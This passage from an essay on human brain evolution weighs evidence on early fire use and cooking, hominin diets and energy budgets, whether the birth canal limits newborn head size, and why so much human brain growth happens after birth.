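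A wildfire is a much less likely explanation at Wonderwerk. Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, studied the bones of small mammals that owls had eaten and coughed up about 30 metres from the entrance. They tested 32 white and grey bones from the lower layer with infrared spectroscopy, which detects how heat has changed the mineral in bone, and with blue light, under which burnt bone glows red when viewed through a filter. Both tests indicated that all 32 had been burnt. The researchers conclude that hominins, most likely *H. erectus*, carried fire in from outside and kept it going until it burnt out.

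The researchers found no evidence of cooking in the cave. The date is also uncertain by 700,000 years, as the archaeologist Nick Ashton points out in Scientific American's *Ancient human ancestors may have first used fire 1.79 million years ago*.

The earliest direct evidence of cooking is about a million years younger than the oldest possible date for that fire. *Evidence for the cooking of fish 780,000 years ago* (2022) reports that fish teeth from Gesher Benot Ya'aqov had been heated to less than 500 °C, which suggests the fish were cooked rather than burned as waste. The oldest evidence that people could make fire comes from Barnham, where archaeologists found two fragments of pyrite, which throws sparks when struck with flint, beside 400,000-year-old campfires. Davis reports in *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England* that pyrite does not occur naturally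 in the area, so somebody must have brought it there.

By a million years ago, *H. erectus* had an average endocranial volume of about 950 cubic centimetres, roughly halfway between the averages for *A. afarensis* and late Ice Age *H. sapiens*. About half of the growth between those two species therefore came before the first direct evidence of cooking.

Cooking could have begun earlier without leaving visible traces. Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, found signs of fire at a site where none were visible, and other sites may hold similar evidence. But hominins who depended on wildfires would have gone back to raw food whenever their fire went out. A brain too large for a raw diet would have needed reliable cooking, and evidence for regular use of fire becomes common only in the last 400,000 years or so.

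*A bioenergetic approach* argues that cooking plants would have added few calories compared with those available from meat, and that hominins first used fire to preserve and protect their prey.

### Was the raw diet really so poor?

Cornélio and colleagues reject the idea that hominins needed cooking to grow larger brains. They kept the figure of 6 kilocalories per billion neurons but changed the rest of the feeding model. They raised the body's needs by nearly half, to 103 × *M*^0.75, to allow for moderate exercise. Because the formula for hourly intake came from primates that live mostly on plants, they dropped it and tried several fixed rates instead.

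The time needed to get enough food depends almost entirely on how many kilocalories a forager can get in an hour. A 70-kilogram human with 86 billion neurons would need about 12 hours a day at 250 kilocalories an hour, 6 hours at 500 and 4 hours at 750. Cornélio and colleagues think that early hominins could have managed about 500. They point to the Hadza and the foragers of the Kalahari, who spend three to five hours a day getting 2,140 to 3,000 kilocalories, or between 430 and 1,000 an hour. But these people have fire, good weapons and fully human brains, so their success does not show how much *H. erectus* could gather without cooking.

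Cornélio and colleagues also argue that primates hardly have to trade body size for neurons. By their calculation, a 110-kilogram gorilla that slimmed down to 100 kilograms could support 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion on the same amount of food. This assumes that the smaller gorilla would gather just as much food. Under the original formula for intake, it would gather less, and losing the 10 kilograms would let it support only about 6 billion more neurons.

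Their fossil argument is stronger. They plotted the largest known brain of each hominin species against the earliest date for that species. A straight line over four million years accounted for 80% of the variation, with no jump when fire appeared. *Homo ergaster*, an early African relative of *H. erectus*, had a brain of 800 to 880 cubic centimetres in a period for which they found no good evidence of controlled fire. *H. erectus* skulls from periods with weak evidence of fire were also similar in volume to those from periods with strong evidence.

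The lower layer at Wonderwerk now dates fire to the period when *H. ergaster* lived, but still shows no sign of cooking. The timing makes it unlikely that cooking started the growth of the hominin brain. Cooking could still have contributed to the later growth from about 950 cubic centimetres to more than 1,300, which overlaps in time with the evidence from Gesher Benot Ya'aqov and Barnham. A steady trend in brain size is compatible with this, because different causes could have kept brains growing at different times.

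Cornélio and colleagues think tools and richer foods are a better explanation. Hominins were eating meat and seeds more than two million years ago. Cutting meat and processing tubers with simple stone tools also reduces chewing, so hominins could have spent less time eating long before they cooked.

### Meat, fruit and starch

Meat has long been the favourite explanation for how human ancestors fed larger brains. It is rich in energy and takes less time to eat than leaves, and its dates fit the growth in brain size better than those for cooking. *Effects of brain evolution on human nutrition and metabolism* reports that primates with richer diets tend to have larger brains for their body size, and that rapid brain growth around the appearance of *H. erectus* coincided with important changes in diet. The feeding model also fits this explanation. National Geographic observed that gorillas eat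 a lot of leaves, so their long feeding hours may reflect a poor diet more than a lack of cooking.

The brain runs mainly on glucose, and meat contains almost none. In *A central role for dietary sugars in human evolution*, Brand-Miller, Hardy and colleagues (2026) asked whether hominins could have eaten enough carbohydrate to fuel the brain. Every 100 grams of brain tissue burns about 5 milligrams of glucose a minute, so a modern brain of 1.4 kilograms uses about 100 grams of glucose a day. Red blood cells and the kidneys also need glucose, as do the fetus and the glands that make milk. The total is 150 to 200 grams a day for a man, 200 to 250 for a woman who is pregnant or breastfeeding, and about 125 for a young child.

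The researchers compared these needs with six diets spanning four million years. The first, a chimpanzee's diet with 5% of its energy from animals, provided about 400 grams of carbohydrate a day. The last, based on modern foragers in warm climates, who get 35 to 50% of their energy from animals, provided about 230 grams. The researchers estimated that the earliest hominins got more than 65% of their energy from the sugars in fruit and other sweet foods. Once people could cook, starch replaced some of the sugar. Modern humans who got 35% of their energy from animal foods would get about 25% from sugars and 25% from starch.

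Brand-Miller, Raubenheimer and Copeland (2026) explain in *Ancient diets relied heavily on sugars and starches* that men would have had enough carbohydrate on all these diets, but pregnant women only just enough. The body can make glucose from protein, but only inefficiently and in limited amounts, and a diet too heavy in lean meat can cause a form of poisoning known as rabbit starvation. Ketones can replace some glucose, but they help mothers less, because the fetus uses glucose to build tissue as well as for energy, and making the sugars in breast milk takes about 80 grams of glucose a day.

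This analysis is better evidence about what hominins needed to eat than about why their brains grew. In the model, carbohydrate was most plentiful when brains were smallest, and the supply fell by over 40% as brains grew, so a growing supply of carbohydrate can't explain the growth. The need for carbohydrate may instead have limited how far meat could replace plants, especially for mothers. Meat and carbohydrate would then both have been necessary, and Brand-Miller calls them "parallel stories" in Smithsonian magazine's *Meat Wasn’t the Only Food That Drove Early Humans to Evolve*.

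It is also uncertain whether *A. afarensis*, the model's starting point, ate like a chimpanzee. The anthropologist Matt Sponheimer says in Scientific American's *How much of our existence do we owe to sugar?* that some fossil evidence suggests a different diet. The palaeoanthropologist Marina Lozano questions whether the model introduces widespread cooking too early. Brand-Miller and colleagues date the mastery of fire to around a million years ago, before the earliest direct evidence of a cooked meal.

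### If a change of diet could move the limit

The number of neurons an animal can support depends on how many hours a day it can feed and how much energy it gets per hour. The length of the day limits feeding time, but meat, stone tools and cooking could each have increased the energy hominins got per hour, and no single one had to supply all of the increase. The limit on brain size for gorillas eating leaves would therefore not have applied to hominins who ate marrow and roasted tubers.

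For the same reason, a shortage of feeding time is a poor explanation for why brain growth stopped. The foragers in Cornélio's comparison spend three to five hours a day getting food, much less than apes spend feeding. Another 100 cubic centimetres of brain would need 23 kilocalories a day, which the foragers could gather in about three minutes even at the lowest rate of 430 kilocalories an hour.

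In a bad season, though, a mother might find nothing in those three minutes, and she would have to feed her own brain and her child's from the same supply. If energy still limited brain size after hominins improved their diet, it probably did so at times like these.

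## Does the birth canal limit the size of a newborn's head?

A mother who can find enough food for a large-brained baby still has to give birth to it. During labour the baby passes through the pelvis, the ring of bone between the spine and the legs. The passage through this ring is the birth canal, and its top opening is the pelvic inlet. If the baby's head or shoulders are too large for the canal, labour is obstructed, and without medical help the mother, the baby or both may die.

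In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named this problem the obstetrical dilemma. He argued that selection for upright walking favoured a small pelvis, while selection for larger brains favoured a roomy birth canal. He thought humans had eased the conflict by giving birth earlier in the baby's development.

*The obstetrical dilemma hypothesis* points out that the term "obstetrical dilemma" now covers several ideas, which need not all be true. Three of them bear on brain size: that human babies fit unusually tightly through the birth canal, that walking keeps the pelvis narrow, and that newborn heads cannot be larger as a result. Babies could fit tightly for reasons unrelated to walking, and a tight fit would not show that the canal had kept heads from getting larger.

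### How tight is the fit?

*Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues, 2016) reports that labour becomes obstructed in 3 to 6% of births worldwide, mostly because the baby is too large for the mother's pelvis. In US figures, this mismatch occurs in 2.3% of births when the baby weighs between 3 and 4 kilograms and 5.8% when the baby is heavier.

Births may have been easier for most of human evolution. Warrener, Lewton and colleagues (2015), in *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*, note that people became shorter and more prone to disease when they took up farming, and that malnutrition in childhood can leave a woman with a narrow pelvis. Abundant food during pregnancy also makes babies larger. The New York Times (2023) reported that Anna Warrener has also questioned whether obstructed labour was ever a major threat to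 women's lives, since blood loss and infection kill far more new mothers.

Even so, human babies have little room. Most have to turn on the way down, because the canal is widest in one direction at the inlet and in another at the outlet. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, observe that people everywhere help women in labour, while other primates very rarely help each other give birth. They argue that midwifery would hardly be so widespread if birth were safe without it.

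The size of a newborn's head relative to the mother's birth canal is called the cephalopelvic fit. Researchers long compared it across primates using measurements designed for human pelvises and human babies, which made the canals of other species look larger than they are. Nicole Torres-Tamayo and colleagues instead used three-dimensional measurements suited to each species to compare the pelvic inlets of 130 females from 29 primate species with newborn skulls, according to Nature Asia's *Childbirth challenges are not uniquely human* (2026). The inlets of non-human primates were on average 11% smaller than earlier estimates, and in some species more than 18% smaller.

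Humans still had the tightest fit of any living ape. But the fit was tighter in several small primates, including squirrel monkeys, tamarins and bushbabies, whose newborns have heads larger than the mother's pelvic inlet. These animals live in trees, do not walk upright and do not have especially large brains, so a tight fit requires neither upright walking nor a large brain. Their babies probably get through because the mother's ligaments and soft tissues stretch.

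Researchers disagree about how tightly a chimpanzee baby fits through the birth canal. Nicole Webb, Martin Haeusler and colleagues used computer simulations of chimpanzee and human births to measure the average gap between the baby's head and the bones around it, allowing for soft tissue. They found the chimpanzee canal just as tight as the human one, according to the University of Zurich's *Birth* (2024). Torres-Tamayo compared the head with the inlet alone, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Webb and Haeusler attribute the difficulty of human birth mainly to the twist in the canal. They also think the pelvis became stiffer when the ancestors of the great apes grew larger, long before hominins walked upright. If so, humans inherited a pelvis that could not stretch like a squirrel monkey's, and then evolved larger babies.

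### Does walking keep the pelvis narrow?

When a person lifts one foot to walk, the body's weight pulls the pelvis down on the unsupported side. The hip abductors, muscles on the outer side of the standing hip, pull it level again. If the hip joint is farther from the middle of the body, the weight has more leverage and these muscles must pull harder. A woman with wider hips should therefore use more energy to walk.

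Warrener and colleagues tested this on about 40 recreational runners. They measured how much oxygen each person used while walking and running on a treadmill, and took MRI scans of 26 of them to measure the distance between the hip joints. This distance accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how much energy people used to walk, and even less for running. Women used 2.19 joules per kilogram of body mass for every metre they walked, and men used 2.14, a difference that could easily be chance.

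The women's hip abductors used about 35% more energy than the men's because the muscles had shorter leverage, not because the women's hips were wider. Their hip joints were only 4 millimetres farther apart on average. The hip abductors account for only about 6% of the energy used in walking, so the extra work would raise the total by about 2%. The experiment was too small to detect this, since its margin of error for the difference between men and women was about 9% of the total.

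The scans also showed that a canal can be wider without the hips being much wider. At the outlet, the women's canals averaged 12.8 centimetres across and the men's 11.3. The hip joints of both sexes were still about the same distance apart, because the ball at the top of the thigh bone is larger in men, which places the centre of the joint farther out.

Grunstra and colleagues think critics have dismissed the role of walking too soon. They cite a reanalysis of Warrener's data in which the energy cost rose slightly with hip width among the women. They add that a group of fit young runners is unlikely to include anyone whose pelvis makes running difficult, and that selection would have removed the worst designs over at least four million years of upright walking. An effect might therefore exist but be hard to find in living people.

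Computer simulations avoid this problem because researchers can widen the pelvis without changing anything else. The University of Vienna's *Rethinking the obstetrical dilemma* (2026) describes how Katya Stansfield and colleagues did this with a model of the body's muscles and bones. Making the pelvis 20% wider raised the total energy used in walking by only about 1%, but the hip abductors did about 10% more work.

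A 1% increase amounts to very little food. At the rate Warrener measured, a 61-kilogram woman uses about 160 kilocalories a day to walk 5 kilometres, so with a pelvis 20% wider she would use between 1 and 2 kilocalories more. Another 100 cubic centimetres of brain would use more than ten times that. The extra energy needed for the wider pelvis would be higher if she walked farther or carried a child and a load of tubers, but still small.

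In *Testing the limits*, Gildee and Kramer (2026) used recordings of ten adults walking to build a model of each person, then moved the models' hip joints 20% and 40% farther apart or closer together. In the widest version, some models had hip joints 27 centimetres apart, compared with at most 19 in the real people. The hip abductors worked harder, but other muscles, such as those that pull the thigh inward, worked less. The muscles' total work stayed within the range of normal differences between people.

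This is a lenient standard, because selection can act on an effect much smaller than the differences between individuals. The models also walked the same way at every width, whereas a real person might lengthen her stride and save some energy. But together with Stansfield's result, the simulations make it unlikely that the energy needed for walking kept the pelvis narrow.

Stansfield suggests that muscle fatigue, rather than energy use, limited the width of the pelvis. If the hip abductors work 10% harder at every step, they may tire sooner on a long journey, even if the whole body uses hardly any more energy. The simulation calculated energy use but not endurance, so this remains a hypothesis. The fossil record does not clearly support it, because early hominins walked upright with pelves that were wide overall. *The evolution of the human pelvis* (Gruss and Schmitt, 2015) reports that this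 wide form lasted for three to four million years. However, Grunstra and colleagues warn that the shape of the pelvis alone does not show how efficiently an extinct species walked.

### The pelvic floor

A wider canal has another drawback, which comes from standing upright rather than from walking. The pelvic floor is a sheet of muscle and connective tissue across the bottom of the pelvis. It is vertical in four-legged mammals and mainly moves the tail, but in humans it is horizontal and holds up the bladder, womb and bowels, as well as the baby during pregnancy. If the opening is larger, a wider sheet has to carry the same weight, so it sags more.

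When the pelvic floor gives way, the organs above it can sink into or out of the vagina (prolapse), or the woman may become incontinent. Barbara Fischer and Stansfield argue that this risk is a key reason why the canal has not become wider. *Human evolution and the obstetrical dilemma* (2026), from the Austrian research institute KLI, summarises their argument. Clinical studies have found more of these disorders in women with wider canals, and the disorders can be severe without medical care.

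A thicker pelvic floor might solve the problem, but it would also make birth harder. The Natural History Museum Vienna's *Trade-offs in the pelvic floor contribute to the evolution of difficult childbirth* describes an earlier simulation by Stansfield and colleagues, which found that a thicker floor is also stiffer, so the mother has to push harder to stretch it. If it were too thick, she might not be able to push the baby out even through a roomy canal.

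The pelvic floor's importance to selection is less certain. Grunstra and colleagues, who support the hypothesis, acknowledge that the size of the canal is only a minor risk factor for these disorders. They also have to infer how the disorders affected survival and fertility in the past from modern medical evidence, particularly from poor countries.

Two Neanderthal pelves provide some indirect evidence. In August 2026, Christoph Zollikofer, Marcia Ponce de León and colleagues published digital reconstructions of both, one from a young woman found in Spain and the other from an 18-month-old child found in Syria. According to the University of Tokyo's *Rethinking Birth and Bipedalism* (2026), the inner parts of the pelvis that matter for birth were similar to those of modern humans, but the outer parts that matter for walking were different. The outer parts differed even in the child, so the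 difference did not come from years of walking differently. Popular Archaeology's *Pelvis morphology of Neanderthals and modern humans* (2026) adds that the hip joints faced a different direction and the muscles had different leverage, which suggests that Neanderthals stood and walked differently.

If walking had set the width of the canal, we might expect species that walked differently to have different canals. Zollikofer and colleagues conclude that the compromise was probably between birth and the stability of the pelvic floor. The fossils fit this explanation, but nobody can test it directly by examining a Neanderthal's pelvic floor. The canals could also be alike because Neanderthal and modern human newborns had heads of similar size. The sample is also small, since the researchers compared the two pelves with only a few others, including a female from Tabun and a male from Kebara (Archaeology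 Magazine, *Study Compares Neanderthal and Modern Human Hip Bones*, 2026).

### What 31,000 scans found

A much larger study compared all these risks in living people. Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, used low-dose X-ray scans of people aged 40 to 80 from UK Biobank, a British health database. They marked 17 points on the pelvis by hand in 293 scans and trained a neural network to find the same points in the rest. They used these points to calculate seven measurements, including three of the birth canal. They then searched the DNA of 31,115 people for variants associated with a wider or narrower pelvis.

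The table gives the main associations for the birth canal.

| | Associated with a narrower canal | Associated with a wider canal |
|---|---|---|
| Childbirth | More emergency caesareans and more labour obstructed by insufficient dilation | Fewer of both |
| Pelvic floor | Less prolapse and incontinence | More of both |
| Walking | Faster pace | Slower pace |
| Joints and back | More back pain, less hip osteoarthritis | Less back pain, more hip osteoarthritis |

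The results for childbirth and the pelvic floor fit a trade-off, since women with narrow canals have more trouble giving birth and women with wide canals have more pelvic floor problems. The evidence about walking is mixed, because a wide canal is associated with a slower pace but less back pain. Hip osteoarthritis mostly affects people after they have had children, so it would have had little influence on selection.

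Xu and colleagues also found that genetic variants associated with a wider birth canal tend to be associated with wider heads in infants and adults. A woman with a genetic tendency towards a wide head is therefore somewhat more likely to have a wide canal. Since her baby inherits half its genes from her, a large-headed baby is more likely to have a mother who can deliver it.

They interpret this as evidence that the brain and the pelvis evolved together. Selection could have produced the link, because babies with wide heads would have been more likely to survive birth if their mothers had wide canals. Or the same genes might widen several bones at once for reasons unrelated to birth. In either case, selection for larger heads would tend to widen the canal too, making it less of an obstacle than if the two varied independently. The study found no link between the shape of the mother's pelvis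 and the length of pregnancy, which counts against Washburn's idea that narrow canals led to earlier births.

All 31,115 people had white British ancestry and modern medical care, so these effects could have been much larger or smaller in the past.

### Why some births still fail

Mitteroecker and colleagues proposed the cliff-edge model to explain why selection has not made the birth canal wide enough for nearly everyone, even though obstructed labour kills mothers and babies. The model requires only a small benefit from a narrower canal or a larger baby.

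In the model, fitness depends on the difference between the size of the baby and the size of the canal. As long as the baby fits, fitness rises slightly as the fit gets tighter, because larger newborns survive better and a narrower canal gives the pelvic floor more support. Once the baby is too large to pass, fitness drops abruptly to zero. Medical data roughly match this pattern. The rate of caesareans varies little with the size of the baby's head until the largest 5 to 10% of heads, where it rises sharply.

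Natural selection can make the average fit between baby and birth canal tighter or looser, but it cannot make every baby just small enough to pass through, because their sizes vary too much relative to each other. Half the baby's genes come from the father, who has no influence on the mother's pelvis, and the length of pregnancy and the mother's diet also affect the baby's size.

In one of the model's examples, a baby who only just fits has a fitness of 1, and fitness falls by 0.1 for each standard deviation that the fit is looser. (About two thirds of births lie within one standard deviation of the average.) The table shows the results for 1,000 births.

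| Distance of the average birth from the edge (standard deviations) | Babies too large to pass, per 1,000 | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 11 | 0.759 |
| 2.0 | 23 | 0.776 |
| 1.7 | 45 | 0.784 |
| 1.4 | 81 | 0.776 |
| 1.1 | 136 | 0.747 |

If the average moves from 2.0 to 1.7 standard deviations from the edge, each baby who still fits gains 0.03 in fitness. Across 1,000 births, these gains are worth 29 extra babies who only just fit, while 22 more babies are too large to pass, so the population gains overall. Moving from 1.7 to 1.4 brings gains worth 28 babies, but 36 more are too large to pass. Average fitness is therefore highest at about 1.7, where 4.5% of births fail.

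The failure rate depends on how steep the slope is. Slopes of 0.05 to 0.13 give rates of 2 to 6%, close to those doctors observe. Mitteroecker and colleagues point out that selection this strong is common in wild animals. But the model has only one adjustable number, so matching the observed rate is a weak test. The model also leaves out a good deal, including males, who inherit the same genes but never give birth. When the researchers added them, a slope of 0.1 led to failure in 11.1% of births instead of 4.5%. Grunstra and colleagues, several of whom helped develop these ideas, acknowledge that the argument rests on a model rather than direct observation.

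Fewer births fail when large babies tend to have mothers with large pelves, because the fit between baby and pelvis then varies less. The genetic link that Xu and colleagues found would have this effect, and so would any influence of the mother's body on the baby's growth. Mitteroecker and colleagues cite births from donated eggs, in which taller mothers had heavier babies with larger heads, although mother and baby were not genetically related.

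### What caesareans may have changed

With a caesarean, a baby too large for the birth canal can survive, as can the mother, and both can pass on the genes that contributed to the mismatch. Mitteroecker and colleagues calculated that the regular use of caesareans over recent decades has already raised the rate of mismatch by 10 to 20% in relative terms, so a rate of 4.5% would have become roughly 5.0 to 5.4%.

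The obstetrician Richard Grossman criticized the prediction in a letter titled *Are human heads getting larger?*, objecting that the 2016 paper cited no evidence that newborn heads had grown. This is a fair complaint about the evidence, but the model does not require larger heads, because narrower pelves could also make mismatch more common. Mitteroecker and colleagues say they cannot tell whether selection is acting on head size or pelvic width.

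An increase this small would be hard to detect in any case. *'Everyone in my family has C-sections'* reports that surgeons now deliver more than one in five babies worldwide, and nearly one in three in the United States. That is far more than the 3 to 6% of births with obstructed labour, so the caesarean rate depends mostly on other things, including hospital practice and mothers' choices.

In *Cliff-edge model predicts intergenerational predisposition to dystocia and Caesarean delivery*, Mitteroecker, Windhager and Pavlicev (2017) derived a prediction that is easier to check. If mismatch is partly genetic, women who were born by caesarean because of a mismatch should be more likely to need one when they give birth. Caesareans do run in families in the United States, but relatives also tend to share diets, attitudes to surgery and sometimes hospitals, so the pattern alone cannot show that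 genes are responsible.

A more direct test compared births from before and after caesareans became routine. Watson and colleagues estimated the fit between baby and pelvis in Swiss records from 1896 to 1939 and French records from 2011 to 2013, about four generations apart. The KLI's *Over the edge* (2026) reports that the results support the model's prediction. Mitteroecker and Fischer, who helped develop the model, were among the authors.

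The comparison is suggestive, but food and health in Europe changed greatly between the two periods, and both affect the size of babies and of their mothers' pelves. The records also come from different countries. To separate an evolutionary change from the effects of better nutrition, researchers would need to show that the genes involved had become more common.

### Is the canal a hard limit?

Before modern surgery, the birth canal set a hard limit in any individual birth, because a baby too large for its mother's pelvis could not be born alive.

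For the species as a whole, the limit could change because the birth canal could evolve. Xu and colleagues attribute 32 to 48% of the variation in pelvic proportions to common genetic differences, which is more than enough for selection to act on. The shape of women's birth canals also varies widely between populations, mostly because of random genetic drift, according to *Human variation in the shape of the birth canal is significant*. Drift could not have produced so much variety if every departure from one ideal shape had been fatal.

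The canal may not have needed to widen much either. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues calculated that for a human baby to be born with 40% of its adult brain size, as a chimpanzee is, its mother would need a pelvic inlet only 3 centimetres wider than average. Some women already have one that wide, as Scientific American reports. The researchers assumed a newborn brain of 640 cubic centimetres, which is 40% of an adult brain of 1,600. For today's average adult brain of 1,330 cubic centimetres, the newborn brain would be about 530, and the canal would need to widen less.

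Smaller increases need very little extra room, because a head that grows in all directions gains volume much faster than width. A brain 10% larger in volume needs a head only about 3% wider. On a newborn head 9.5 centimetres across, that is about 3 millimetres. That extra width could still be fatal for a baby who would otherwise only just have fitted, but selection could widen the canal by the same amount.

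A wider canal would also have had drawbacks, probably for the pelvic floor and perhaps for the hip muscles. The canal is therefore better understood as one of several constraints on head size. A slightly larger newborn head meant more failed births, a weaker pelvic floor, or some of each, and the average head would have stopped evolving to be larger once these harms outweighed the benefit. The risk of failed birth is unusual because a slightly larger head doesn't affect most births but causes death in a few that would otherwise have succeeded.

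The canal also limits only the head's size at birth, so adult brains can become larger if more of their growth happens afterwards. Late Ice Age *Homo sapiens* had adult brains about 13% larger than today's, and all were born without safe caesareans. If their heads at birth were also 13% larger by volume, they were about 4% wider. Their mothers may have had roomier pelves than women in later farming populations, which would confirm that the canal's width is not fixed.

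The birth canal is therefore a poor explanation for why adult brains did not evolve to be larger. It could still have limited their size indirectly, by forcing more of the brain's growth to happen after birth, but only if that later growth had disadvantages.

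## Why does so much human brain growth happen after birth?

A newborn human brain has a volume of 350 to 400 cubic centimetres, as Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues report in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (2012). That is a little under 30% of its adult size, whereas a chimpanzee's brain is about 40% of its adult size at birth. Washburn thought human babies were born early so that their heads would fit through the birth canal. If he was right, the size of the canal explains why so much brain growth happens after birth.

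Biologists call newborn animals altricial if they are helpless, like mice, which are born blind and naked. Precocial animals, such as foals, can see and move about soon after birth. Most primates are fairly precocial. Human newborns can see and hear, but they cannot crawl or cling to their mothers. The zoologist Adolf Portmann called this condition secondary altriciality, because it evolved in a lineage whose young are otherwise born fairly developed. He estimated that a human pregnancy would have to last 18 to 21 months for the baby to be as developed as a newborn chimpanzee.

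### What the percentage measures

The table compares brain growth in the two species. The adult volumes come from Tattersall's survey, and the chimpanzee newborn's volume is calculated as 40% of the adult's.

| | Chimpanzee | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn brain (cm³) | 160 | 375 |
| Adult brain (cm³) | 405 | 1,330 |
| Share of adult size at birth | 40% | 28% |
| Growth after birth (cm³) | 245 | 955 |

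A human newborn's brain is more than twice as large as a chimpanzee newborn's. It is still a smaller percentage of its adult size, because the adult human brain is more than three times as large as the adult chimpanzee's.

The newborn brain can therefore be a smaller percentage of adult size without babies being born any earlier or less mature. Adult *Homo sapiens* of the late Ice Age had brains of about 1,499 cubic centimetres. If their newborns had brains the size of today's, those brains were 25% of adult size, compared with 28% today.

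Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues compared newborn and adult brains in 140 species of placental mammals in *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* (2023). The share of adult brain size reached by birth fell faster in the human lineage than in any other because adult brains became unusually large. Human newborn brains were not smaller than expected for a primate. Primates born with a larger share of their adult brain size were not clearly further along in brain development, so the share was also a poor guide to maturity.

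### How early are human babies born?

Human newborns look much less premature by other measures of maturity. The table shows how long a human pregnancy would have to last for the baby to match other apes or the general primate pattern.

| Basis of the estimate | Matching pregnancy (months) |
|---|---|
| Portmann's estimate | 18 to 21 |
| Share of adult brain size at birth | 16 |
| Mother's brain and body size, habits and ancestry | 11 |
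| Stage of brain development | 10.7 |
| Hundreds of bodily and behavioural traits | About 9, the actual length |

Gómez-Robles and colleagues derived the estimate of 10.7 months from a model based on 18 mammal species, whose brains pass through nearly the same events in the same order. The model places each event on a scale from 0 to 1. Humans are born at 0.695, and the other great apes at 0.728 to 0.756.

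They also used the model to estimate which events had moved from before birth to after it during hominin evolution. Only 13 of 215 events had moved, or about 6%. Most were the start of myelination in some part of the brain, when cells begin to wrap nerve fibres in a fatty sheath that speeds up signals. They calculated this from each species' estimated brain size and length of pregnancy, because fossils do not preserve myelin.

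The last row of the table comes from research reviewed by Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*. Human newborns were about as mature overall as great ape newborns, except in their ability to move. Similarly, Gómez-Robles and colleagues report that captive chimpanzees tested in their first month differed clearly from human babies in only one of 25 traits, muscle tone. Much of human babies' helplessness seems to be physical weakness and slow motor development.

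### Was human pregnancy cut short?

If birth came early to let the head through, human pregnancy should be shorter than expected for a primate. Dunsworth and colleagues tested this in 21 primate species by comparing the length of pregnancy with the mother's body mass. Human pregnancy lasts 38 to 40 weeks, which is 37 days longer than expected. Only orangutans have a longer pregnancy for their size. Human newborns also have twice the body mass of newborn gorillas and brains that are 47% larger.

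Whether human pregnancy is short depends on the comparison. It is about two months shorter than the table's estimate of 11 months, which takes account of the mother's brain size. A pregnancy can be long for a woman's body size but short for the time a human brain takes to grow.

Grunstra and colleagues accept that human pregnancy is not unusually short for a primate, but they still think the baby's need to fit through the birth canal influenced the length of pregnancy. Pregnancy could have become longer during human evolution and still be shorter than it would have been with a wider canal.

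Dunsworth's estimate that a chimpanzee-like newborn would need a canal about 3 centimetres wider may be too high. She and her colleagues treated the head as a sphere and allowed for skin, bone and membranes around the brain, which gave a diameter of 11 to 12 centimetres instead of the usual 9. If a 9-centimetre head grew in proportion to the brain, it would need less than 2 centimetres of extra width.

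The best evidence for Washburn's account comes from hominins with much smaller brains. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* used reconstructed pelves to simulate australopithecine births. For an adult brain of 450 cubic centimetres, the newborn's brain would have been 180 if it were the same percentage of adult size as in chimpanzees, or about 125 if it were the same as in humans. In the simulations, newborns with the ape-like percentage were generally too large for the birth canal, so the researchers inferred that australopithecines already had a human-like one.

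That would mean that, before brains became large, the birth canal had already shifted some brain growth to after birth. But this conclusion is based on a few reconstructed pelves and estimated head sizes. Burkart and colleagues cite fossil evidence that the human pattern of brain growth appeared millions of years after upright walking, so researchers still disagree about when the shift happened.

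### Does the mother reach an energy limit?

Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that the mother's energy supply, not her pelvis, determines when birth happens. People can burn a great deal of energy for a day, but not for months. Dunsworth and colleagues put the most a person can normally sustain at 2 to 2.5 times the basal metabolic rate. A fetus needs more energy as it grows, and they argued that labour begins when it needs more than the mother can supply.

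Dunsworth and colleagues took their main data from 12 British women. Before pregnancy, the women had a basal metabolic rate of 1,446 kilocalories a day and used 2,275 in total. Their total energy needs, including the energy stored in new tissue, rose to 2,834 kilocalories a day by week 24. The increase then nearly stopped, and by week 36 they needed 2,903, or twice their basal rate. Dunsworth and colleagues put the limit at about 2.1 times the basal rate, which for these women was roughly 3,040 kilocalories a day. They calculated that another month of pregnancy would probably have exceeded it. Babies grow more slowly after birth, so the mother can stay within the limit while breastfeeding.

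In *Take it to the limit*, Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023) tested whether labour starts when the mother reaches an energy limit, using 12 studies of 303 women in eight countries. On average, the women's energy needs kept rising until birth instead of levelling off. In four of the studies, average needs exceeded 2.1 times the basal metabolic rate by week 36, and a Swedish group reached 2.39 times. If an energy limit triggered labour, women further from it should give birth later. Dutch women reached only 1.86 times the basal rate at week 34, yet their pregnancies were not unusually long.

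The fetus would also have to be implausibly large to push its mother past 2.1 times her basal metabolic rate. An average newborn weighs about 3.35 kilograms and needed some 300 kilocalories a day shortly before birth. Cordey and colleagues calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms and use about 750 kilocalories a day to push her past that rate.

Some of these measurements are weak. One of the four studies that found energy use above the limit included only six Gambian women and compared them with different women who were not pregnant. Two other studies did not measure women's energy use outside pregnancy, so Cordey and colleagues used averages from other sources. Even without the weakest studies, it looks unlikely that labour starts when a woman's energy use reaches a fixed limit of about twice her basal rate.

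Energy could still have affected the length of pregnancy over evolutionary time. If a longer pregnancy used food that a mother could otherwise have put towards her next child, selection might have favoured an earlier birth even though no woman was at her energy limit. But a mother still has to feed her baby after birth, and breastfeeding uses more energy than pregnancy does.

Other proposals combine these influences. *Reconsidering the developmental origins of adult disease paradigm* suggests that the mother's metabolism adjusts the baby's growth and the length of pregnancy to the size of her pelvis. If so, as women in a population become taller, their pregnancies should become longer and their babies heavier.

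### Who supplies the energy for a mammal's brain?

In 1981, before this argument about labour, Robert Martin proposed that mothers' energy limits brain size. He and Karin Isler later updated this idea in *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution* (Martin and Isler, 2010). Most of a mammal's brain grows before weaning, using energy from its mother. Martin therefore expected adult brain size to depend on how much energy the mother could provide and for how long.

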